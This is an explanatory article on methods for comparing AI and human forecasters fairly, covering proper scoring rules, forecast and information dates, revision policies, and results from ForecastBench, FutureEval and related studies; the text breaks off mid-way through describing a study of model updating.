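# Comparing AI and human forecasters fairly when timing and revisions differ

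## What does a comparison between AI and human forecasters measure?

A forecast is a probability or a number that someone assigns to a future event, such as a 30% chance that a ceasefire holds until March or 2.4% inflation next year. Governments, banks and companies use forecasts to plan. Good ones are slow and expensive to produce because skilled people have to read, argue and revise. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same work. They ask models and people questions about the future and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Some studies find the models less accurate than skilled humans, some find them about equal and others find them more accurate. These results differ partly because the models have improved and partly because evaluators set up the comparisons differently.

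### One question and its dates

In February 2025 Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, asked whether Elon Musk would attend that year's Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The question was binary, meaning the answer could only be Yes or No. Under its rules, the answer was Yes if public reports placed Musk anywhere within the stadium grounds during the game on 9 February, and No otherwise. Musk did not attend, and Metaculus recorded the answer as No on 11 February. That moment, when the outcome is settled and scoring can begin, is called the question's resolution.

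The forecast date is the day a forecaster makes or last confirms a forecast. Metaculus gave the Musk question to AI programs, which it calls bots, and to a team of paid human forecasters, which it calls Pros. According to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, bots had one hour to answer each question that season and Pros had two days, and only the last forecast before the question closed counted. The Musk question closed on 7 February, so its horizon, the time between forecast date and resolution, was four days, although the game had settled the answer after two.

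The information date, the latest day from which a forecaster could have used information, is harder to determine. A person who reads the news on the morning of 7 February has an information date of 7 February. A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, often many months before anyone asks it a question. Without a search tool, a model answering the Musk question might have had an information date in the previous summer. Evaluators can move that date forward by supplying news. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave its models two- or three-sentence summaries of news articles, filtered by publication date. The models' information therefore extended past the training cutoff but stopped before resolution, which came an average of 38 days after the forecast.

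### Scoring a forecast

The Pros put the chance of Musk attending at 78% and the bots put it at 20%, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Evaluators usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the probability of Yes and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Musk did not attend, so the Pros scored 0.78² = 0.608 and the bots scored 0.20² = 0.04. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Evaluators average the score over many questions because the result on a single question is mostly luck. If Musk had attended, the Pros would have scored 0.048 and the bots 0.64.

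The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the event really has probability p. The expected Brier score of a forecast f is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The other term, p(1 − p), is uncertainty that nobody with the same information could remove, and it cancels when an evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from another's on the same question. On the Musk question, the bots had the better expected score if the true chance was below 49%, the midpoint between the two forecasts of 20% and 78%.

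Some natural-looking scores reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will show a six should answer 17%, which would earn 0.72 on average under this score, but answering 5% would earn 0.80.

The logarithmic score is proper and penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect and larger negative numbers are worse. The Pros gave No 22% and scored ln 0.22 = −1.51, while the bots gave it 80% and scored ln 0.80 = −0.22. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. The Brier score for the same mistake rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens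 would score minus infinity, which is why Metaculus restricts binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Relative scores compare a forecaster with another forecaster or a reference forecast. A skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's average loss divided by the reference forecast's average loss. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so against that reference a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 has a skill score of 1 − 0.10/0.25, or 60%. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report the same quantity as a share of the possible improvement. A head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. On the Musk question, it is 100 × ln(0.80/0.22), or 129 points in the bots' favour. Metaculus' Peer score averages a forecaster's head-to-head scores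 against all the other participants. Metaculus also publishes a "skill score", but builds it from head-to-head scores and sets it to 0 for one older model, GPT-4o, so its values are not percentages.

The newer Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so perfect foresight scores 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* to make scores easier to read, and argued that it stays strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader disputes this in a comment under the post and is right for a single question, where the index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome and so rewards exaggeration, as the die score does. Over hundreds of questions, luck changes the average Brier score so little that the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears.

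### The people and the systems

"Human forecasters" can mean at least five groups of very different skill. Members of the public answer surveys, usually for a small payment and without much time. A platform crowd consists of everyone who chose to forecast a question on a site such as Metaculus. The site's Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, is more accurate than most of its contributors because individual errors partly cancel. On a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, the price serves as the crowd's forecast. Superforecasters are selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Metaculus pays pro forecasters, whom it chooses for their past accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Professional economists mostly forecast numbers such as growth or inflation, often in regular surveys run by central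 banks, so evaluators measure their errors in percentage points and seldom have probabilities to score.

AI forecasters vary just as much, so a result for one design is weak evidence about the others. A model on its own uses only its training and the prompt. A model with search first collects recent news. Metaculus' own bots, for example, generally run an internet search, add the results to a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and submit a combination of the five forecasts. Larger systems add more models and more steps. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, describes one from the company Cassi AI in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It breaks a question into sub-questions, retrieves and filters news for each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning before it produces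 a probability.

### ForecastBench and FutureEval

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose questions have no answers yet when forecasts are submitted. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 binary questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series using templates, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their average over the past year. The organisers build each set ten days before forecasts are due and record that day's market price or data value, called the freeze value. AI teams download the questions at midnight and have until the end of that day to submit, according to the institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The Baseline leaderboard covers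 bare models, while the Tournament leaderboard allows systems to use search, several models and the freeze values of market questions. Systems join the Tournament leaderboard after 50 days. The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally. For the human comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to forecast 200 questions. The superforecasters worked alone for about half of a nine-day period, then saw and discussed one another's forecasts. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute's 2026 finding that AI has likely reached parity with them depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

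Metaculus' contest, FutureEval, began in 2024 under the name AI Benchmarking. It has a leaderboard of models that all run on one fixed prompt, a $50,000 bot tournament every four months, and a human baseline from the site's community and its Pros (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros forecast on 99 of them. The questions are binary, numeric or multiple-choice. Each question is open to Pros for three days and to bots for the last hour and a half of that period (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). Pros can read and comment on one another's forecasts, but the bots receive neither the forecasts nor the comments. Metaculus scores the forecasts that stand when the question closes, then compares a team of ten bots with the team of Pros, using each team's median on binary questions. It picks the bot team by performance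 on questions that the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the questions used in the comparison cannot get a bot onto the team.

### The difference that matters and the choices behind it

Both contests try to estimate one number. For N questions, let aᵢ be the AI's forecast on question i, hᵢ the human's forecast from the same information date, oᵢ the outcome and L a loss such as the Brier score. The quantity of interest is

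D = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(aᵢ, oᵢ) − L(hᵢ, oᵢ)],

the average difference in loss. A negative D means that the AI was more accurate. For the Musk question alone, D is 0.04 − 0.608 = −0.568. A comparison is fair when it estimates D with both sides on the same questions, with the same information date and under rules that the evaluator set before seeing the results. Each symbol in the formula stands for something that the evaluator has to choose.

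The date of a forecast affects the comparison through aᵢ and hᵢ. A forecaster allowed to wait until kick-off could have checked whether Musk was in the stadium, and a good score would then have shown only that the forecaster could look up the answer. Even careful designs leave small differences in how recent each forecaster's information is. A FutureEval bot answers in the last hour and a half, while a Pro who answers on the first day and never returns has news up to three days older. In ForecastBench, people and models had only roughly the same information environment, although Karger and colleagues describe it as the same. A superforecaster could follow the news for nine days, whereas a bare model on a dataset question had a value that was ten days old.

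A revision policy is the rule for whether, when and how often forecasters may change their forecasts, and for which forecasts count towards the score. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster skips the first day, then answers 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. On a scale where 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100, this forecaster gets 27 if the score is averaged over the five days and 68 if only the closing forecast counts. Metaculus uses the time-average on its main site and the closing forecast in its bot tournaments. If an evaluator took one side's score from the main site and the other's from a tournament, the scores could differ this much even if both sides had made identical forecasts.

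The choice of questions can reverse the sign of D. Metaculus displays the Musk question on its FutureEval page with two others on which the bots did far better than the Pros.

| Question | Pros | Bots | Outcome | Brier gap in bots' favour | Head-to-head points for bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would China's youth unemployment rate exceed 18.0% for August 2024? | 6% | 62% | Yes | 0.74 | 234 |
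| Would Elon Musk attend the 2025 Super Bowl? | 78% | 20% | No | 0.57 | 129 |
| Would a Metaculus bot reach the top 100 of an early-2025 tournament? | 0.7% | 81% | Yes | 0.95 | 475 |

The bots' average Brier score is 0.07 and the Pros' is 0.83 on these three questions. Metaculus chose them as examples of large bot wins, but the Pros were ahead over the full question sets of the two seasons they came from. Few evaluators would choose questions by result, but any selection rule, such as taking only popular markets or only data series, favours some kinds of skill over others.

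The same table shows how the error scale and the treatment of extremes affect the result. The tournament question accounts for 42% of the bots' total advantage by Brier score and 57% by head-to-head score, because the logarithm in the head-to-head score penalizes the Pros' 0.7% forecast so heavily. If an evaluator dropped that question as an outlier, the average Brier gap would shrink by 13% and the average head-to-head score by 35%. Numeric questions also differ in their units. To average an error of ten cents in the price of petrol with an error of ten thousand cars in Tesla's deliveries, an evaluator must first divide each by a reference size, and the choice of that size determines how much each question counts. Some extreme forecasts are also excluded before scoring. FutureEval's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, and Metaculus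 acknowledges that bots therefore avoid penalties for their worst forecasts. The Metaculus website also stops people from entering such forecasts.

The evaluator also has to decide whose forecasts aᵢ and hᵢ are. The median of several people's forecasts usually beats a typical member of the group, so comparing a single run of one model with a panel's median is a harder test for the AI than comparing it with one panellist. Panel size also matters, and it varied widely in the 2024 ForecastBench surveys, where each question received an average of 49 answers from the public but only eight from superforecasters, and sometimes as few as three.

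## How much does the date of a forecast affect its score?

Forecasts usually become more accurate as resolution approaches because forecasters learn more. Suppose a parliament will vote on a bill in three weeks, and the best estimate today is a 60% chance that it passes. Next week a small party will announce its position. Support would raise the chance to 90%, opposition would lower it to 30%, and the two are equally likely. A forecaster who answers today has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One who waits for the announcement has an expected score of 0.09 if the party supports the bill and 0.21 if it opposes it, or 0.15 on average.

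The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the 30 points by which the announcement moves the forecast, and the same relation holds in general. Let pₛ be an early forecast and pₜ a later one that uses the same information plus whatever has arrived since. If the later forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given 30% happen 30% of the time and so on, then

E[(pₛ − o)²] − E[(pₜ − o)²] = E[(pₜ − pₛ)²].

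The right-hand side is never negative, so a forecaster who uses news well can expect error to fall with waiting, or to stay level while nothing relevant happens. Error may barely fall in the ten days before a scheduled data release, with almost all of the improvement coming in the minute after it. Waiting can still worsen the score on a single question. If the party opposes the bill and it passes anyway, the forecaster who waited scores 0.49 and the early one 0.16.

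Suppose two equally skilled people forecast the vote, one before the announcement and one after. We would expect their scores to differ by 0.09, and an evaluator who ignored the dates might attribute that gap to skill. By comparison, the superforecasters' median forecast beat the best language model by 0.026 in ForecastBench's 2024 round.

### Evidence from human tournaments

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2016), in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, compare a person forecasting rain for tomorrow with one forecasting rain for next week, who will naturally look worse. They studied a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, using 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-outcome questions between 2011 and 2013. Their model, leaving out random error, is

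y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ.

Here y is the probability that a person gave to the actual outcome, converted to a scale without upper or lower limits, and t is the number of days until the question expires. The question's easiness moves from b₀ far in advance to b₁ at the end, at a rate set by b₂. The person's ability is θ, and λ is how much ability matters on that question. As an invented example, suppose an average forecaster would give the actual outcome 60% far in advance and 95% at the end, with b₂ at 0.03 per day. The model then implies 65% with 80 days left, 79% with 30 and 90% with ten, which give Brier scores of about 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01.

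In the real data, b₁ was higher than b₀ on all but one of the 133 questions, so nearly every question became easier with time. Merkle and colleagues then estimated some people's ability from ten forecasts each and compared the estimates with the same people's results on 66 other questions. The rank correlation was 0.48 for plain Brier scores, 0.59 for Brier scores standardised within each question and 0.73 for the model. Standardising already adjusts for question difficulty, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.73 suggests that allowing for dates helps. The model also penalises confident mistakes less than the Brier score does, which may explain part of the rise.

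*Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy* found a similar pattern among 326 volunteers who forecast 188 questions in 2018 in a second tournament, IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Questions stayed open for 68 days on average, and among those that lasted at least 12 weeks, average accuracy kept improving until resolution. The researchers also tried to predict each person's accuracy on later questions from their background, test results and record on the first 80 questions. The prediction explained 34% of the differences between people when the record allowed for question difficulty but not dates, and 41% when it allowed for both. Ignoring dates therefore favours late forecasters and also makes real differences in skill harder to see.

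### Ten days in ForecastBench

ForecastBench's data allow a direct measurement because they include both the freeze value for each market question and the market price on the due date, usually ten days later. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, scored both prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The freeze values had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date prices 0.0767, an improvement of 0.0076, or about 9%. If the due-date prices were calibrated, the formula above implies that prices typically moved by about nine percentage points (the square root of 0.0076) between the two dates.

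The improvement varied a lot between questions. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so there was little left to learn about them. If those questions contributed nothing to the average improvement, scores on the others improved by about 0.015 on average.

The leading AI system's advantage over superforecasters is smaller than the ten-day improvement. On 11 August 2026, Cassi AI's system had an adjusted market score of −0.0220, and the superforecaster median was −0.0173. Each score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the due date, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. The ten-day improvement is 1.6 times the 0.0047 gap between the two scores. If markets improve at a constant rate, they would improve by 0.0047 in about six days.

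A one-week difference between the information dates of two equally good forecasters could therefore produce a lead as large as Cassi's, or hide one. Timing may not explain Cassi's lead, though, because both sides could read news published after the freeze date, and a single forecaster may gain more or less from ten days than a market does. The lead may also be due to chance. The superforecasters' score is based on 57 resolved questions from 2024, while Cassi answered different questions in 2026, and the two 95% confidence intervals (−0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi, −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters) overlap almost completely.

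Timing matters less when the gap between forecasters' scores is large. On market questions in the original 2024 results, the superforecaster median scored 0.074 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 0.107. Ten days at the measured rate would account for less than a quarter of that difference. Recent gaps are much smaller. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Metaculus' Pros beat the bot team by 0.26 head-to-head points per question, a gap well within chance. That is like giving the actual outcome 80.2% instead of 80.0%, and a few hours of extra news could easily outweigh it.

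The figure of 0.0076 applies only to market questions. On dataset questions, how much old information worsens a score depends on the series. One question in the 2024 round asked whether the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, France, would be higher on a later date than on the due date, 21 July. The freeze value, 17.95°C, was from 12 July. A forecaster who knew that 21 July was unusually hot could expect a cooler day to follow, but one who had only the 12 July reading would not have known about the heat. The due-date value helps much less with a share price, because past prices are of little use in predicting whether the next change will be up or down.

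### Fresh and stale forecasts in one panel

An AI system can answer a question in minutes on the final day, while a human panel usually needs days or weeks. In the 2024 ForecastBench round, Karger and colleagues froze the questions on 12 July and set 21 July as the due date. The superforecasters' exercise lasted nine days, so it began around 12 or 13 July if it ended on the due date. According to Karger and colleagues' conference slides, the public survey ran for about ten days, from the creation of the questions to the due date. Members of the public answered 20 questions in a single one-hour survey, so those who took it early had no second stage in which to update their forecasts.

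Accounts of how the superforecasters took part differ. Dominus writes that all 39 forecast once, on 21 July. That was the due date for the whole set, and some forecasts must have been made earlier, because the exercise had an individual stage followed by a group stage. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026), a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' services, describes them as "working largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" fits poorly with a group stage that filled roughly half of the exercise. "Minimal updating" is fairer, since nine days leave much less room for updating than a question that stays open for months.

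The reply also objects that the human baseline dates from 2024. The adjustment compares each side with the market on its own due date, so an older baseline does not give an AI system fresher news about any question. However, this comparison does not show whether the market was equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026.

A panel's median can stay the same even after some panellists have taken news into account. Suppose eight panellists forecast the parliamentary vote from the start of this section, and that this time the right forecast is 40% before the announcement and 80% after it. Five panellists answer before the announcement and never update, while three answer after it. The median is 40%, the same as if all eight had answered before the announcement. If one of the first five updated, the median would rise to 60%, and if a second did, it would rise to 80%. The mean would change more gradually,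 and would be 55% with three answers from after the announcement. An equally skilled AI system that forecasts on the last day answers 80%. If the bill passes, the AI scores 0.04 and the panel's median of 40% scores 0.36.

The evaluator could keep only the three fresh forecasts, but a smaller panel has larger random errors. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) discusses this trade-off between recency and crowd size, using the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, whose horizons can run to several years. As a rough example, suppose the panellists' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the evaluator takes the mean. Cutting the panel from eight people to three adds 0.003 to the expected squared error. If the news justified a 40-point change, keeping the five stale forecasts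 adds 0.0625, so the evaluator should drop them. If it justified only a five-point change, keeping them adds 0.001, so the larger panel is better.

Metaculus' Community Prediction avoids a sharp cut-off by giving more weight to recent forecasts. According to *Kairosis* (2024), methods for combining static forecasts are well developed. It proposes a method for forecasts spread over time that uses change-point detection, a statistical technique for finding when a series shifts.

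An AI forecast made on the final day can also be out of date if the model has no search tool, so an AI and a human who forecast on the same day may not have the same information.

### How to match the dates, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to give both sides the same deadline and score what each has submitted by then. Forecasters could still submit well before the deadline, so the evaluator should also ask panellists to reconfirm every forecast shortly before it. That takes more of their time and probably shrinks the panel, because everyone has to be available at once. Skilled panels are already expensive. Karger and colleagues guaranteed each superforecaster $1,000, or $39,000 for the group before bonuses.

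Matching dates also removes an advantage AI systems have in practice. A minister who needs an estimate this afternoon may have to choose between a fresh AI forecast and a panel's median from last week. The AI forecast might be the better choice even if the panel would be more accurate with equally recent news. An evaluator who wants to inform that decision should compare the forecasts that would be available at the time, report the difference in dates, and not describe the result as a difference in skill.

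For questions that stay open for weeks, the evaluator can choose one moment in advance and score each side's latest forecast as of that moment. Metaculus calls the result a spot score. It needs only one forecast per side and is easy to explain, but it ignores forecasts from before and after the chosen moment. The latest forecast may be weeks old, so the evaluator needs to limit its age. Scoring at a late moment can also hide an earlier difference. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters stayed at 100% that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, while an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90% before converging with them. A spot score taken just before the decision would have shown almost no gap.

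When an AI system has already made its forecasts, the evaluator can pair each one with the human forecast standing that day. This would help with Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which states that its forecast dates differ. The AI company Mantic generated its forecasts on 16 June, FutureSearch generated its forecasts from 7 to 27 July, and the Metaculus probabilities beside them are from 11 August, so the Metaculus crowd had eight more weeks of news than Mantic. An evaluator would use the last Metaculus value recorded before each AI forecast and discard any question that had none.

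If both sides have forecasts on several days, the evaluator should average the differences within each question first and then across questions:

D = (1/J) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ [L(aᵢⱼ, oⱼ) − L(hᵢⱼ, oⱼ)],

where J is the number of questions and nⱼ the number of matched days on question j. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the same two-step average for daily Brier scores in an earlier IARPA tournament. Without the first step, a question with 100 matched days would count 20 times as much as one with five. Pairing requires a dated history of the human forecasts, which platforms usually keep and one-off surveys often lack. It also produces less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, since 100 daily differences on one question all depend on a single outcome.

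The most informative remedy is to collect forecasts from both sides at fixed times, such as 90, 30 and seven days before a question's scheduled end, and plot each side's average loss by horizon. A gap in accuracy can then be measured in days. If humans reach a Brier score of 0.10 thirty days ahead and the AI reaches it only twenty days ahead, the humans have a ten-day lead. This method requires the panel to forecast each question repeatedly, and it needs enough questions at every horizon to limit noise.

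ForecastBench gets a curve with less work on dataset questions by collecting forecasts for up to eight resolution dates at one time, from seven days to ten years away, but the last results from the July 2024 round are not due until July 2034. When evaluators cannot collect new forecasts, they can estimate the effect of time with a model like that of Merkle and colleagues, but the estimate depends on the curve they assume.

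Horizons also have to be measured back from a question's scheduled end, not from its actual resolution. A question such as "Will the minister resign by 31 December?" can resolve in March only if the answer is Yes. An AI system that learns it is forecasting seven days before a March resolution could work out the answer from the date alone. Measuring from the scheduled end removes that clue, but questions that resolve early then drop out of the later points. AI and human forecasters remain comparable at each horizon because they face the same questions, though part of the curve's slope reflects the changing mix.

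## What changes when only one side may revise its forecasts?

Matching forecast dates makes the start of a comparison fair. If the question then stays open for weeks, a forecaster who may revise can use later news, while the other must keep the original answer. Changing the revision policy can also change which side scores better, even if every forecast stays the same.

### Four policies and one question

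Under a first-forecast policy, the evaluator scores only each side's first forecast. Under a last-forecast policy, the evaluator scores only the forecast standing when the question closes. Under a daily-average policy, the evaluator scores each side's most recent forecast every day and averages the daily scores. Under free revision, both sides may change their forecasts at any time, and the evaluator uses either last-forecast or daily-average scoring.

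Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and resolves Yes. A human forecaster starts at 50%, moves to 80% after 50 days and to 95% after 90. An AI system answers 60% on the first day and never forecasts again, so its Brier score is 0.16 on every day. The human's daily average is

0.50 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.0025 = 0.141,

where the weights are the shares of the 100 days for which each forecast stood. Now suppose instead that the AI also revises, to 75% after 50 days and 90% after 90.

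| Policy | Human | AI | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast only | 0.250 | 0.160 | AI |
| Last forecast only, AI never revises | 0.003 | 0.160 | Human |
| Daily average, AI never revises | 0.141 | 0.160 | Human |
| Last forecast only, both revise | 0.003 | 0.010 | Human |
| Daily average, both revise | 0.141 | 0.106 | AI |

When both revise, the AI does worse than the human from day 50 onwards but still has the better daily average, because its better first forecast counts for half of the days.

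The daily average also depends on when the question resolves. If the event had happened after 80 days, the human's average would have been 0.171, and the AI that never revised would have won. The human wins only if the question stays open for at least 88 days.

Evaluators who use daily averages need a rule for people who join late. Otherwise, someone who first forecasts ten days before a question closes is scored only on those ten days, when the answer is easiest to predict. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule used by the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won an IARPA forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. For the days before a participant's first forecast, the project filled in the average score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group.

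### Two early studies

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament and allowed it no revisions. GPT-4 could not decide when to update, so a researcher would have had to choose the moment and supply the news, contributing part of the skill the study was meant to measure. To keep the comparison even, Schoenegger and Park recorded the human crowd's median at the end of the day on which GPT-4 forecast. This excluded later human revisions, although some people in the crowd may already have revised by then.

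On 23 binary questions, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. Later revisions cannot explain this gap because the policy excluded them. But GPT-4 had older information, since it relied on its training and the background text Metaculus supplied with each question.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, let the AI forecast repeatedly. Their system searched for news, summarised the articles and combined six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. They tested it on 914 questions that had already resolved, limiting each search to articles published before a simulated forecast date. Each question had up to five such dates, with date k falling

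(close − open − 1)^(k/5)

days after the question opened. For a question with a 70-day window, which was about the average, the dates are roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after opening. The researchers dropped any date after resolution, averaged the scores within each question and then averaged across questions. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149.

One objection is that this average gives the early dates too much weight. Platforms such as Metaculus weight people's scores by how long each forecast stood, and an AI system's later forecasts should be its best. On the 70-day question, the first three forecasts get 60% of the weight in a simple average. If each forecast were weighted by how long it stood, those three would get about 40% and the fourth would get 58%.

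Weighting by time instead of taking a simple average would probably improve both scores, but the crowd's more than the system's. Over the first three dates, the system trailed by 0.024, less than its overall deficit of 0.030. On a separate set of validation questions, it beat the crowd at the first three dates and lost at the last two. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model kept hedging as the evidence became decisive.

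The system also started afresh at each date, without seeing its earlier answers, so its five forecasts were not revisions in the human sense.

### Hourly AI estimates against an economists' survey

In LiveMacroEval, the AI systems revise much more often than the humans. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, asked four AI agents with web search to estimate 16 US economic statistics before their official release. Such estimates are called nowcasts because they concern the current or just-ended period. The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3. For statistics published between December 2025 and early May 2026, they produced a new nowcast every hour from the last week of the month being estimated until the release.

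The main human baseline was the median estimate from Bloomberg's survey of economists. Bloomberg usually starts publishing this consensus only in the final week before a release. To compare errors over the earlier weeks as well, Zhao and colleagues applied the first published value to those weeks. Another baseline was a statistical model that forecast once, at the start of each window.

Carrying the consensus backward favours the economists in the early weeks, because an AI estimate made three weeks before the release is compared with a human estimate that may use two more weeks of data. In the last days, the AI agents can have the advantage because they search for news every hour, while the consensus changes only if enough economists send in new estimates. Bloomberg allows economists to revise until the announcement, so this is a difference in habits more than in rules. Even so, the consensus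 error on the housing statistics stayed flat in the days before release.

Housing is also where late updating helped the agents most clearly. Their nowcasts of building permits, housing starts and home sales kept changing and typically ended with smaller errors than the consensus, most consistently for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four agents also beat the consensus on producer prices and on the ISM services index, a monthly survey of service companies. On the services index, the agents' errors fell during the final days while the consensus error rose. The agents also beat the consensus on the monthly change in employment, but the consensus error was large throughout, so late news is a less likely explanation.

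Even with hourly revisions, no agent improved on the consensus for consumer prices, retail sales, household spending or the PCE price index, the inflation measure that the US Federal Reserve targets. These error comparisons cover only the February and March 2026 releases, so one unusual month could have produced any of the results.

The choice of which nowcast to score mattered most for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main score uses each agent's last nowcast before the release. The researchers also tried using the median of each agent's nowcasts from the previous day, compared with the consensus at the end of that day. On a scale where 0 means a tie with the economists, this lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of the statistical model that never revised. GPT-5's score moved from 0.004 to −0.017, a change that chance could easily explain.

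### Is updating part of human skill?

Good Judgment argues that discussion and updating are essential to superforecasting, so a comparison that restricts them understates human skill. The company would prefer an ongoing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on a public dashboard. It also considers knowing when not to update a skill. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, prices in futures markets shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. By the company's account, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

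Data from the 2011–2015 tournament support the claim about updating. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people who forecast 481 questions without seeing one another's forecasts. On average, these people made 2.0 forecasts per question and revised them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points at a time.

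People who updated often had first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were better. How often people updated predicted the accuracy of their last forecasts more strongly than the size of their revisions did. Scoring only first forecasts would therefore miss skill at updating entirely. The difference is large enough to matter in a comparison with AI. The study's model, converted to the Brier scale used here, predicts that someone who makes 2.8 forecasts per question will score about 0.03 better than someone who makes 1.1, a gap similar to the superforecasters' 2024 lead in ForecastBench.

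Small revisions mainly reflected a good first forecast, since people who started close to the right answer had less need to move. The researchers also recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger and smaller revisions. Making each revision 20–30% larger improved the average score of the last forecasts by only 0.3%, so people on the whole did not greatly underreact or overreact.

It is harder to show that updating caused the better scores. Frequent updaters also looked at more information and scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness. The project randomly assigned about half of its participants to an hour of training. In an article for Scientific American, the researchers report that trained people updated more often and in smaller steps, and were more accurate. But the training also covered other skills, such as using base rates (how often similar events have happened before),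 which could have improved accuracy directly. Among the superforecasters, those who updated more often were not significantly more accurate than the rest.

Good Judgment's claim about updating is therefore well supported for ordinary forecasters but less certain for the company's own forecasters. The 515 people worked alone, so their results cannot settle the claim about discussion. For that claim, the company relies on the project's randomised comparisons of teams and individuals.

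### Do language models update well?

A rule that freezes an AI system's first forecast hides any skill the system has at responding to news, but it puts a system that responds badly at little disadvantage.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 tests. Six models gave a probability as of the day the question opened and another after reading a later news item. The study compared each change with how far the human crowd's forecast moved over the same period. It used the crowd as the standard because one cannot tell from an outcome how far a forecaster should have moved on one piece of news.

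The models' forecasts moved much less than the crowd's. The direction of change in their stated probabilities (up, down or none) matched the crowd's at most 35% of the time. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving that model all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest, reduced the figure to 44%.

The design probably exaggerates the problem. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not record a change of two or three percentage points, but a change that small still counted when the crowd made it. In the main test, a model saw a single news item, while the crowd's change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened. All six models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results are weak evidence about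 leading systems.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 resolved questions from the prediction platform Manifold. Each model forecast every question under four conditions: no evidence, neutral background, a short summary of facts, and a fuller briefing. Another language model wrote the background, summaries and briefings. In one version of the test, that model was given the outcome and instructed not to reveal it, and in the other it was not given the outcome.

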